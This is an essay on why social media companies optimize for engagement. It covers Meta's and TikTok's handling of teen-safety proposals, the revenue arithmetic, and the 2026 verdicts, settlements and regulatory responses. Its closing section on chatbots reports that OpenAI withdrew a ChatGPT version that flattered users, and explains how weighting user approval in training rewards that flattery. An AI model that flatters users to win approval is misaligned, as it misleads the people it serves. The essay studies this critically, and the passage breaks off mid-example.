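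Outside events often determined when a feature launched. TikTok's staff were told to finish new parental controls by 23 March 2023, the day its chief executive was due to testify before Congress. One employee wrote that the features were "nothing new, sadly" and that the team had discussed them all the year before. Rakova and colleagues also found that companies often acted on responsible AI only after pressure from the press or regulators. An employee whose proposal fails might therefore benefit from keeping it ready for the next time the company comes under such pressure.

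### How good were the proposals?

A company can reject a safety proposal because it is a bad idea. The districts' lawyers had no reason to include such cases in their brief, so the decisions it describes probably make Meta and TikTok look more hostile to safety than they were. Some of the proposals in the brief would also have had drawbacks for users.

Teenagers had complained "bitterly" to Meta's researchers about Instagram's ranked feed, which made it harder to find posts from close friends. A researcher who proposed returning to chronological order testified that colleagues laughed at the idea and told her it would lower engagement. That was a poor reason to reject the proposal, but the decision itself is easier to defend. In February 2018, Facebook had almost entirely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of its users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm*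 (2021), those users had a worse experience while Facebook made more money.

The 2020 election experiments provided similar evidence, since a mostly chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that such feeds may not improve social media, partly because much of what Facebook shows fits together well only when software ranks it. But neither test measured whether teenagers could find their friends' posts more easily, and a separate friends-only feed might have made those posts easier to find without changing the main feed.

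Private accounts have drawbacks too. A 15-year-old who posts drawings or songs may want strangers to see them. One Meta employee complained that the 2021 version badly hurt teenagers' engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The objection is serious if those metrics covered unwanted messages. But if they mostly counted rule-breaking posts, they would have missed the harm the change was supposed to prevent.

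Respect for users' choices doesn't explain why TikTok gave all teenagers a limit they could bypass. A hard cap would have overruled those who were happy with how they used the app, but half of the teenage participants in the company's focus groups wanted limits they couldn't simply ignore. TikTok could have offered a strict limit to teenagers who wanted one and a softer limit to everyone else.

Executives knew the risks of Instagram's beauty filters but still disagreed about whether to allow them. Meta banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in October 2019 and consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended keeping the ban. In May 2020 Zuckerberg decided that people could make and share the filters but Instagram would not promote them. A senior executive with two teenage daughters wrote to him that it wasn't "the right call given the risks". Zuckerberg testified in 2026 that he was balancing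 wellbeing against free expression and that the result was "quite a reasonable" one. An internal document also listed "competitiveness/growth" as a key consideration. Growth may have influenced him, but so may free expression, since a ban does restrict what adults can do with their own pictures.

The Take a Break decision is the hardest to explain as Meta simply turning down a bad idea. Nobody knew whether teenagers would welcome or resent a reminder that was on by default, and Meta could have found out in a few weeks. Leadership refused to allow the test because the company might have had trouble switching the feature off again.

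## Why do business incentives keep the objective in place?

Meta shelved its first plan to hide Instagram's like counts after a test in which advertising revenue fell by 1%. That is a lot of money for a company of Meta's size, and competitors would welcome any time that users stopped spending on its apps. Executives may also believe they don't have to choose between profit and wellbeing, because people eventually leave a product that serves them badly. Long experiments at Google and Facebook partly support this belief. But people also keep using products they wish didn't exist, and these users look the same as satisfied customers in retention figures.

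### What 1% of time is worth

For a platform funded by advertising, the basic formula is:

revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per minute × price per ad

Suppose someone spends 40 minutes a day on an app and sees one ad a minute, and advertisers pay half a cent for each ad. That person brings in 20 cents a day. If they spend 24 seconds less on the app each day, their time on it falls by 1%, and so does the revenue, other things being equal.

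Meta reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Advertising makes up over 97% of the company's revenue (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán et al., 2026, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*), and an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta therefore earned about $17 in advertising revenue per daily user over the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

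If all of Meta's users spent 1% less time on its apps and the other factors that determine its revenue stayed the same, Meta would lose about $630 million in revenue a quarter, or $2.5 billion a year. Its operating profit for the quarter would have been about $22.9 billion without a one-off $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. Because most of Meta's costs would remain, the lost revenue could have cut that profit by as much as 2.7%.

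Meta also depends on earning more from each user, because the number of users now grows slowly. In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price. Together, these increases account for the 28% rise in revenue (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average person saw roughly 11% more ads, through longer use, more ads per minute or both.

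### Where the formula misleads

The $2.5 billion estimate is rough because the four terms affect one another. A company that loses some viewing time can show more ads in the time that remains, and advertisers may bid more for scarcer ad space. In Instagram's like-count test, revenue fell more than three times as much as time spent. In late 2017, by contrast, Facebook's advertising revenue kept growing fast while the company reduced the time people spent on the site.

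A subscription service earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing, as TedSanders pointed out about Netflix, but its engineers may still try to increase viewing. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) quotes Netflix researchers who found that longer viewing was strongly correlated with retention, so they judged new algorithms by viewing time as well as cancellations.

Subscriptions may also appeal to few people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a social media platform with a paid, ad-free version, and about 17% of users chose it. Profits and the benefit to users hardly changed overall. They conclude that advertising is a fairly efficient way to pay for social media, since people mind ads much less than fees. However, they hold content quality constant, so their conclusion doesn't address the worry that advertising gives companies a reason to fill feeds with worse posts.

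The formula also does a poor job of explaining Meta's decisions about teenagers. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue, according to the Daily Journal. That is under $2.5 billion a year at Meta's current revenue, so if every teenager halved their time on the apps, Meta would lose less than 0.5% of its advertising revenue. Private accounts for teenagers should have been an easy decision if only current income mattered.

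Meta's long hesitation makes more sense if it saw teenagers as future adult users. Its growth team had estimated that private accounts would lose it 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. If each would otherwise have become an average daily user, worth about $69 a year, the users lost in one year would eventually cost Meta about $100 million annually. Users lost in later years would add to that amount. This probably overstates the cost, since some of those teenagers would have joined later anyway.

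### The argument from retention

Tom Cunningham, who later led the workshop paper on ranking signals, argues that executives mainly want long-run retention rather than time spent, and treat engagement as a means to it. He thinks they would give up substantial engagement for more daily users, and accept fewer users now if they were confident of having more later. If so, a company has a selfish reason to find out what people value.

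One explanation is that individual teams have short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure, and that better measurement would benefit both users and shareholders. Experiments support part of this. Ranking a feed by engagement instead of by date raises long-run daily users by 1 to 9%, so people seem to get something from it. Demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts usually improves retention too, as it did in Facebook's two-year test.

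Most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, so it is hard to tell which one executives want. Cunningham points out that most listed platforms report their number of active users to investors, and knows of none that reports total engagement. Meta comes close, though, by publishing the growth in ads shown, which depends on both how many people visit and how long they stay.

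Companies also value engagement for its effect on other users. When someone comments on a friend's photo, the friend has more reason to open the app. An ordinary A/B test can miss much of this benefit because it compares individual users. Platforms are therefore generally willing to accept slightly lower retention in a test if engagement rises.

The retention argument is weakest for what Cunningham calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Reducing it often hurts retention, but platforms do so anyway because some decision-makers feel a moral duty to, and because advertisers, regulators, app stores and employees put pressure on them. Moderation often accounts for around 5% of a platform's total costs, although the effect of such content on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

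### Fewer ads and fewer notifications

Google found that showing fewer ads could be as profitable as showing more. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes experiments that measured how its search users learn from the ads they see. People who saw or clicked on poor ads became less likely to click on later ones, and good ads had the opposite effect. An ordinary test ends before most of this learning happens, so it makes extra ads look more profitable than they are.

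Linden (2022), in a blog post on the study, explains that to show more ads, a search engine has to go further down its list of candidates, so the average ad gets worse. Suppose four ads together get 100 clicks per thousand searches, and the bottom two account for 20 of those. Removing those two reduces clicks by 20% at first. But if users come to trust the remaining ads more and click on them 25% more often, the total returns to 100.

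Google later halved the number of ads on mobile search. Hohnhold and O'Brien write that such cuts are probably neutral "or even positive" for business in the long run, while Linden says more firmly that Google makes more money with fewer ads.

Facebook got a similar result with notifications. Its analysts sent some users only the few notifications that those users were predicted to rate most highly in a survey. These users were more satisfied but visited less often, and after a test of normal length the company might have concluded that it had to choose between satisfaction and visits. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the analysts say they had a hunch that happier users would eventually come back more, so they let the experiment run for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than in the comparison group.

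Both results show that a company can harm its own business by trusting short tests. But they concern interruptions, which annoy people much as clickbait does, so they are weak evidence about a feed that is pleasant and hard to leave.

Even for ads, Google's result doesn't carry over well to social media. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave 1,810 American Facebook users a browser extension that hid most ads for one group. That group saw 82% fewer ads but spent only 6% more time on the site. The effect stayed small over 19 weeks, and hiding the ads didn't change how much money people wanted to give up Facebook.

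Meta has run a much larger version since 2013, in which a random group of users never sees ads. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing ads raises time spent by about 9% on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. If halving the ads raised Facebook use by half as much, or 4.5%, the company would still show 48% fewer ads in total, and the price of each ad would have to nearly double to make up for that. Most people apparently tolerate a lot of annoyance before they leave a social network, so the company has little reason to remove it.

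### Why companies seldom wait a year

The notification test took a year because behaviour changed slowly. A team running a test that long has to maintain two versions of the product and accept worse metrics in one of them. Teams with quarterly or half-yearly targets have to care about short-term results, even though Zuckerberg testified that he doesn't care about the next quarter.

Suppose cutting notifications lowers visits by 2% in the first quarter and 1% in the second, has no effect in the third, and raises them by 1% from the fourth quarter on. A team with a half-year target will miss it. Visits are up in the fourth quarter, but the total for the year is still down. The change takes a year and a half to break even, and by then the engineer who proposed it may be on another team.

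This can happen even if everyone involved wants what is best for the company in the long run. A manager who sees a 2% loss after two weeks doesn't know whether it will reverse, and most losses may not. Waiting a year to find out is difficult, especially with dozens of changes to assess.

Google avoided some of this delay by using its long experiments to build a model that predicts long-run effects from short-run measurements. Later teams could immediately factor the expected future damage from a bad ad into their decisions. A platform could try to build a similar model for wellbeing, but it would first need to run long experiments that measured it.

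### People who stay because others do

Better retention forecasts would still not distinguish people who come back because they benefit from those who come back for other reasons. Some return out of habit, as the 2020 experiment that paid people to cut down their use suggested, and others return because everyone they know is on the app.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some participants would later get a randomly chosen offer if their answers implied that they would accept it, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The students also put a dollar value on deactivating when other participants at their university were asked to do the same, and on a deactivation required of all participants there,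 including themselves.

| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user quits and others are asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users and nonusers | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The first row compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it, so it doesn't prove that students value the app. The average user would pay $24 to live on a campus without TikTok, so if life on that campus counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one to quit is $55 worse, or −$79. A student with these preferences therefore keeps using the app and appears in TikTok's retention figures as a loyal user.

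About 90% of users wanted money to quit while others stayed. Yet 60% of TikTok users would have been better off, by their own valuation, if everyone quit, so at least half of TikTok users must have been in both groups. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on the app's presence.

*Product market traps in social media*, a follow-up policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports the students' reasons. Among those who used the apps but wanted them gone, fear of missing out was the most common explanation, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The students also valued Maps, which has no social side, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without it.

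The payments suggest that TikTok is the bigger trap, but the survey answers suggest that Instagram is. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the app. More TikTok users were willing to pay for a month without it than wanted it gone for good. Perhaps some of them wanted a shared break from TikTok but would have wanted it back afterwards.

College students also live unusually close together, and older users may care less about what their friends are watching. Some of the economists have since founded Nomo, a company that organizes group breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in the result. The finding is still a serious problem for the retention argument, because it shows how people can stay for a sensible reason without being better off.

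It also gives companies a reason to make life worse for nonusers. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X blocks them from reading full threads. If such a restriction brings in more users, the company's metrics will improve even if nobody enjoys the app more.

### Would companies welcome a joint limit?

Students who would all like to quit together need some way to coordinate. Companies might be in a similar position, each chasing engagement only because the others do. That depends on what they would earn if they all held back.

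Imagine two companies that each choose between seeking engagement and restraining it, for example by ending autoplay. The numbers are invented profits, with the row company's first. In one version of the market, mutual restraint pays 11 each:

| | Rival seeks engagement | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Company seeks engagement** | 10, 10 | 13, 6 |
| **Company restrains** | 6, 13 | 11, 11 |

If the rival seeks engagement, the company earns 10 by doing the same and 6 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the company earns 13 by seeking engagement and 11 by also holding back. Seeking engagement is the better choice in both cases, so both companies do it and earn 10, although both would earn 11 if they held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each would gain 2 by breaking it. Both would welcome a binding agreement or a law with the same effect.

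In another version, mutual restraint pays only 9:

| | Rival seeks engagement | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Company seeks engagement** | 10, 10 | 13, 6 |
| **Company restrains** | 6, 13 | 9, 9 |

Both companies again seek engagement, and an observer would see the same behaviour as before. But a binding agreement would now lower each company's payoff by 1, so both would oppose it. Users might gain from restraint in either case.

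Some evidence supports the outcome the tables share, that a company that restrains itself alone loses business to its rival. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg rejected the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. He found that TikTok and YouTube "compete fiercely over a meaningful share of Meta's business", as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports. After India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians increased their time on Facebook by over 60% and roughly doubled their use of Instagram, according to PPC Land's *federal court dismisses ftc antitrust case against meta*.

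The choice between 11 and 9 depends on how much of the lost time goes to rivals. A joint limit could return that time to the company, but it wouldn't bring back time that people now spend asleep or playing games. Goodman and colleagues paid Android users $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram over four weeks, and tracked what they did instead.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
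|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat | 14% | 32% |
| The other of Meta's two apps | 5% | 13% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| Other apps | 18% | 5% |

Even if a joint limit returned every minute that had gone to YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, Facebook would recover 14% of its lost time and Instagram 32%. Both would still be well below where they started, which makes the table with 9 a better fit.

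The economists worked for Meta in the FTC case, and Meta's defence benefited from evidence that its apps compete with many other activities. Their estimates are also imprecise. The share of Instagram time that moved off the phone could be from about zero to nearly 60%. In the 2020 election trial, people who left Instagram spent all the freed time in other apps. Some of the browser and off-phone time may have gone to rivals' websites or other devices.

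How much the companies would lose by showing fewer ads depends on how advertisers respond. If every large feed had 5% fewer ad slots and advertisers spent the same total, the price of each slot would rise by about 5%, and the companies would lose almost nothing. Any gain in long-run retention might then bring the payoff to 11. But advertisers can move their money to search engines or television. Goodman and colleagues couldn't estimate how readily advertisers switch, even between Facebook and Instagram.

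The answer probably also depends on the kind of restraint. Demoting clickbait can raise a platform's retention even if its rivals do nothing, so neither table applies and a company that measures for long enough should do it alone. A strict daily time limit is much more likely to lower profits for every company, in which case companies would have little reason to ask for one. Breaking up the large platforms might not help either. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that more, smaller networks would free people from the trap, and a company with more rivals may have even more to lose by restraining itself alone.

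Meta has recently shown some interest in joint limits, since parts of its 2026 settlement with the states depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, sees a clear economic incentive for Meta to have its competitors face the same limits. But this doesn't show which table is right, because a company that already has to restrain itself would prefer its rival to be restrained too under either one. It earns 6 if the rival carries on as before, and 11 or 9, depending on the table, if both are limited.

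## Have courts and regulators changed what the teams optimize?

In 2026, lawsuits pushed Meta to accept time limits and other protections for teenagers, some of them similar to ideas that had failed in its own launch reviews. But as the parties describe the terms, Meta's teams can keep pursuing the same goals within those limits. European regulators and some American researchers want rules that cover the ranking formula and the targets behind it. Such rules would be harder to write and, in the United States, harder to defend in court.

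### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

A New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, and returned a $375 million verdict. In August a judge ordered the company to pay the state another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, reports that the judge also ordered five years of safety measures for teenagers, including a limit of 90 hours a month (an average of three hours a day).

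According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories. The comparison suits an order for child safeguards, because a court can make a factory cut its smoke without telling the owner what to manufacture.

In Los Angeles, the young woman whose lawyer had asked Zuckerberg about addiction won a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Damages alone don't oblige a company to change a product, and these sums are small for Meta. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares the $942 million from New Mexico with a 2025 profit of about $60 billion, so Meta earned that much in under six days. Repeated verdicts are a greater worry for the company, since a thousand like the one in Los Angeles would cost $6 billion.

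The states' trial in Oakland was due to last through October, but Meta settled less than ten days after it began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Before the settlement, jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and the plaintiffs' psychology expert, according to the Daily Journal. They never decided whether executives' public statements about addiction were false, the question that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had left to the jury in June.

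She signed the agreement as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that Texas settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico kept to its own cases, and Florida was still suing in November. Keller also mentions a $25 billion judgment that New Mexico has won against Meta, which is more than the whole settlement with the other states but comes from a data privacy case.

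The consent judgment took effect on 27 August and set a six-month deadline for the product changes, according to PPC Land's *meta blocks teens from facebook and instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That deadline falls in late February 2027, so in early December it is too soon to measure the changes' effects.

### What Meta agreed to

The central term limits users aged 13 to 17 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) calls this a hard cap and says it will last five years. Meta must also interrupt a teenager's session after 15 minutes without a break, with further pauses at 60 and 90 minutes. The limit is about 60 hours a month, stricter than New Mexico's 90, but it excludes time on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, and on other companies' apps.

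JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists further terms, including stronger age checks and more control for parents. Several resemble features that Meta previously made optional or declined to restrict.

| Term for teenagers | What Meta had done before |
|---|---|
| Mandatory pauses | Offered Take a Break as an option, which 0.45% of users adopted |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., and fewer notifications at night and during school | Offered Quiet Mode as an option, which 0.26% of users adopted |
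| Like counts hidden by default | Shelved the plan in 2020, then offered it as an option |
| Restrictions on some filters that alter people's appearance | Lifted a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters in 2020 |

Making a feature a default or a requirement instead of an option matters a great deal, as Meta's own test of hidden like counts showed. *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (Meta, 2026) describes the daily limit as something teenagers can't turn off and the night block as a default.

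None of the terms JURIST lists concerns the weights in Meta's ranking formula, the targets of its product teams or the tests a change must pass before launch. Meta's summary of the main changes mentions only time limits, night blocks, notifications and parental controls. The states got particular features past Meta's launch review, but an employee who proposes a safer feed will probably still face the same review.

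One term does affect ranking, by requiring Meta to offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalized. This may not change much, since only a few percent of users on most platforms use the ranking controls. If 5% of teenagers chose the alternative, the usual value model would still rank posts for the other 95%, and Meta could still decide how much weight that model gives a comment.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can examine relevant company data, systems and records and talk to staff, but can't see material covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. This is far more access than outside researchers usually get. The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. But the auditor's job is to compare what Meta does with what it promised, so a team that meets every time limit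 and still judges its launches by sessions may not have broken any promise.

Meta says it has already dropped the goal that worries critics most. "We do not goal on teen time spent today," a spokesperson told TechCrunch, whose report appears in TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*. The statement could be true even if a guardrail still blocks any change that makes teenagers spend much less time on Instagram. The public would need to see Meta's launch criteria to know whether such a guardrail exists.

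### How a two-hour cap changes a team's incentives

A cap can weaken the incentive to raise engagement without changing anybody's targets. Suppose four teenagers would use Instagram for 20, 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day without a cap. A team then makes the feed harder to leave, and each wants to stay 20% longer.

| Teenager | Old feed, no cap | New feed, no cap | Old feed, two-hour cap | New feed, two-hour cap |
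|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| B | 40 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| C | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| D | 200 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Total minutes | 360 | 432 | 280 | 312 |

The new feed gains the company 72 minutes a day without the cap and 32 minutes with it. The heaviest user, who is probably the most likely to have lost control, no longer adds to the gain, so the cap does provide real protection. But the team still benefits from making the feed harder to leave, and all of that benefit now comes from teenagers who were below the limit.

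Most people use Instagram for well under two hours a day, so a two-hour cap is unlikely to affect the typical user. Meta's own milestones put average use at 46 minutes a day in 2026 across users of all ages, though teenagers may use it more. People can also regret an extra 20 minutes just as much after 40 minutes of use as after 140.

The cap could also improve what teams optimize. Once a teenager reaches two hours a day, the company can gain more of their time only if they come back on more days. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a team competing for return visits has more reason to offer something worthwhile. How well this applies to real teenagers depends on how many open Instagram out of habit.

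The pauses could also produce useful evidence, since they resemble the test that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested for finding people who stay only on impulse. If 40% of teenagers closed the app when a pause interrupted one kind of video and 10% when it interrupted another, more of those watching the first kind had probably already had enough. A team that cared about wellbeing would rank that kind lower, though a team that cared about sessions could use the same figures to choose the videos people are least likely to leave during a pause.

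### Payments that depend on rivals

Meta will pay the states at least $12 billion, and roughly another $5 billion if its competitors make similar commitments. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office names those competitors as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. If the conditions are met, a second phase of the settlement will restrict teenagers' time further.

Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". The company argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. Goodman and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since about a third of the time that adults cut from Instagram went to YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. Displacement is a good reason to restrain TikTok as well, but a weaker reason for Meta to hold back its own stricter limits, because some teenagers would still spend less of their evening on these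 apps.

The condition also suits Meta commercially. As the payoff tables for two competing companies showed, a firm that already has to restrain itself does better if its rival is restrained too. The extra $5 billion, spread evenly over ten years, would cost $500 million a year, at least a fifth of the advertising revenue Meta currently gets from teenagers. So Meta either cares a lot about having its rivals under the same rules or doesn't expect to pay.

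Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. The 51 attorneys general will receive an average of about $235 million each, or $333 million if the full sum is paid. The difference, around $98 million each, depends on what other companies do.

TikTok then settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to come if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's, even though some of the wording is identical. Alabama is also part of the Meta settlement, so it stands to gain money both if TikTok accepts terms like Meta's and if other states settle with TikTok. Those interests could conflict if TikTok holds out for weaker terms.

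Minnesota's attorney general expects Meta's settlement to become a template that will "fundamentally transform" how the industry designs products for young people. If the other companies adopt it, teenagers may well spend their evenings differently, but adults' feeds will not change because the time limits and other protections apply only to users under 18.

### Rules aimed at the recommender system

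European law already regulates ranking more extensively. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. It lists adapting recommender systems as one way to do this. Since 2023 it has also required these platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, much like the option American teenagers are about to get.

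The European Commission has begun to apply the law to addictive design. In preliminary findings in February 2026, it told TikTok that it thought the app's basic design needed to change, for example by phasing out endless scrolling, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings as false. The Commission issued further preliminary findings on addictive design in July.

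Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can respond to, and the Commission can't impose a fine for the breach until it makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. At Meta's current revenue, that would be about $15 billion, nearly as much as the American settlement could cost over ten years.

A demand that a company adapt its recommender system is a demand to change the software's objective, but it is hard to tell whether the company has complied. Facebook could truthfully say it had adapted its system if it added a prediction of users' survey answers, even with too little weight to change the order of posts. A regulator would need to look at results, for instance by asking for a comparison between users with the old ranking and users with the new one.

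*Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 report, proposes that platforms publish the weights in their value models and the metrics they use to judge product teams. It also proposes that platforms keep long-term holdout groups and report what those groups show about the value people get from the service.

The first two disclosures cover the objectives of both the teams and the software, whereas X's published code covers only the software's. A company that published only its team metrics could announce an appealing goal while its software still counted a comment as worth 15 likes. If it published both, outsiders could check a claim such as Meta's about teenagers' time. For example, if the launch criteria forbade any fall of more than 0.1% in teenagers' sessions, the claim would be accurate but rather misleading.

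Disclosure wouldn't require companies to choose better weights. It would work through embarrassment, lawsuits and competition, and staff have told researchers that bad publicity does influence companies. A table of weights probably wouldn't generate much bad publicity, although Facebook's weight on the angry reaction did make headlines in 2021.

### The free speech objection

American courts treat some ranking as speech, which limits what a state can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The majority left open how the law treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The ranking that a Meta employee called "principle-less" might therefore have less protection than a feed built on a view of what is good for people. That would make it harder for Meta's lawyers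 to defend, since the best constitutional argument for a feed is that it reflects the company's own views about what belongs in it.

Courts can block even small design rules. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a California law on personalized feeds for minors stand while the case continued, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. Meta has since agreed to hide like counts.

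Critics see the Meta settlement as a way around the Constitution. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concern that the states won concessions that courts would have struck down in a law. Keller adds that the people affected, including children, had no real chance to oversee or challenge the deal. For example, neither Meta nor the attorneys general represented the interests of a 17-year-old who wants to be able to read at half past midnight about a protest.

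A reasonable reply is that Meta could have hidden like counts at any time without violating anyone's rights, and a company may promise in a settlement what it was already free to do. This reply works well for like counts, but less well for terms that the states would be worse off for abandoning, or that Meta is paying them to spread to its competitors. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the settlement isn't perfect but contains many of the protections her organization had been "fighting for across the country".

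Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a court challenge than orders about ranking, since governments often require companies to publish facts about their products. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A platform would probably argue that its ranking weights also reveal editorial judgements, though that argument is weaker if the weights look more like engineering settings.

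### Evasion and lost personalization

Teenagers can get round a time limit by giving a false age, which is why the age checks matter so much to the settlement. Companies could get round a limit on ranking weights by changing what they predict. If a regulator capped the weight on comments at 5, a platform that had been using 15 could replace its comment prediction with a "conversation score" equal to three times the predicted chance of a comment. At a weight of 5, this would add as much to each post's ranking score as before, so the order of the feed would stay the same. Publishing the weights would reveal this only if the platform also had to explain what each prediction means.

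A company can relabel team metrics just as easily. It might say that it judges teams by "user value" and measure that value by time spent, using Zuckerberg's reasoning that people do more of what they find valuable.

Publishing the weights also helps people who want to game the feed. Once X had published its high weight on copied links, any author could ask readers to copy them. The company can change the weight again, but it then must publish the new one. Delaying publication by a few months might reduce this problem while still letting researchers compare the weights with their effects.

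Time limits are harder to game in this way, and they don't require a court to understand a value model. But they treat all minutes alike, which was Lenhart's objection to screen time as a measure of wellbeing.

Limits on personalization also have drawbacks. If one teenager in a thousand loves medieval music, a feed that treats everybody the same will either bore the other 999 with it or never show it. Either way, it loses the gain that Besbes and colleagues found in serving fans of niche items. Facebook's chronological feed also showed more posts from untrustworthy sources than its algorithmic feed did.

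These drawbacks are a reason to change what personalization optimizes for instead of removing it. *Better Feeds* proposes roughly this, and the European demand could achieve something similar, though either would require the company to measure something it may prefer not to know.

### Liability and internal research

The New Mexico verdict was about concealment. A company can only hide harms that it knows about, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest not to survey users at all. A study of teenagers' sleep might cost a million dollars and then contribute to a verdict of several hundred million. Meta's staff had already begun to think this way by 2023, when they worried about how a study's name would look if it leaked.

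A company that never studied whether its product causes harm can still be liable, because negligence law can cover dangers it ought to have discovered, and a jury may think badly of it for not asking. But Snap's lawyers have fewer damaging surveys to explain than Meta's do, and other companies have probably noticed that doing less research leaves less evidence for plaintiffs to use.

A firm that still wants to do the research can try to keep the results confidential by having lawyers commission it and claiming privilege over the report. Courts don't accept every such claim, and facts aren't privileged just because a lawyer asked for them, but an auditor limited to nonprivileged records could face a long dispute over each document. The product team might not see the results either, and then it couldn't use them to improve the feed.

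One remedy is to make the research compulsory. If every large platform had to survey its holdout groups each year and publish the answers, a company couldn't protect itself by not asking, and a bad result would be less damaging because its competitors would have to publish theirs. Courts could also give credit to firms that found a problem and promptly fixed it. Choosing the survey questions would be hard. A platform that only had to ask whether a single video was worth the viewer's time could comply every year without learning whether people regret spending the whole evening watching.

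## Do teams that build AI chatbots face the same problem?

Companies that make chatbots also have trouble telling what users like from what is good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that test users had preferred, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Like social media companies, OpenAI tracks how often people come back. But it gets most of its revenue from subscriptions and business customers, and every answer costs money to produce, so it has had less reason than Meta to want long sessions. That began to change in February 2026, when OpenAI started putting ads in ChatGPT.

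### How users' approval shapes a chatbot

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training. Engineers first train the model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

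The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. Developers can learn what users like from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. They also commonly ask people to choose between two responses and train a second model to predict their choices. Staff decide how much each signal counts, much as a feed team chooses the weights in a value model.

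Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a café serving soggy cereal is a good business idea. One reply explains why it would probably fail, and another calls it bold and original. In this invented example, each reply's total score is its quality score plus a weight times its chance of getting a thumbs-up.

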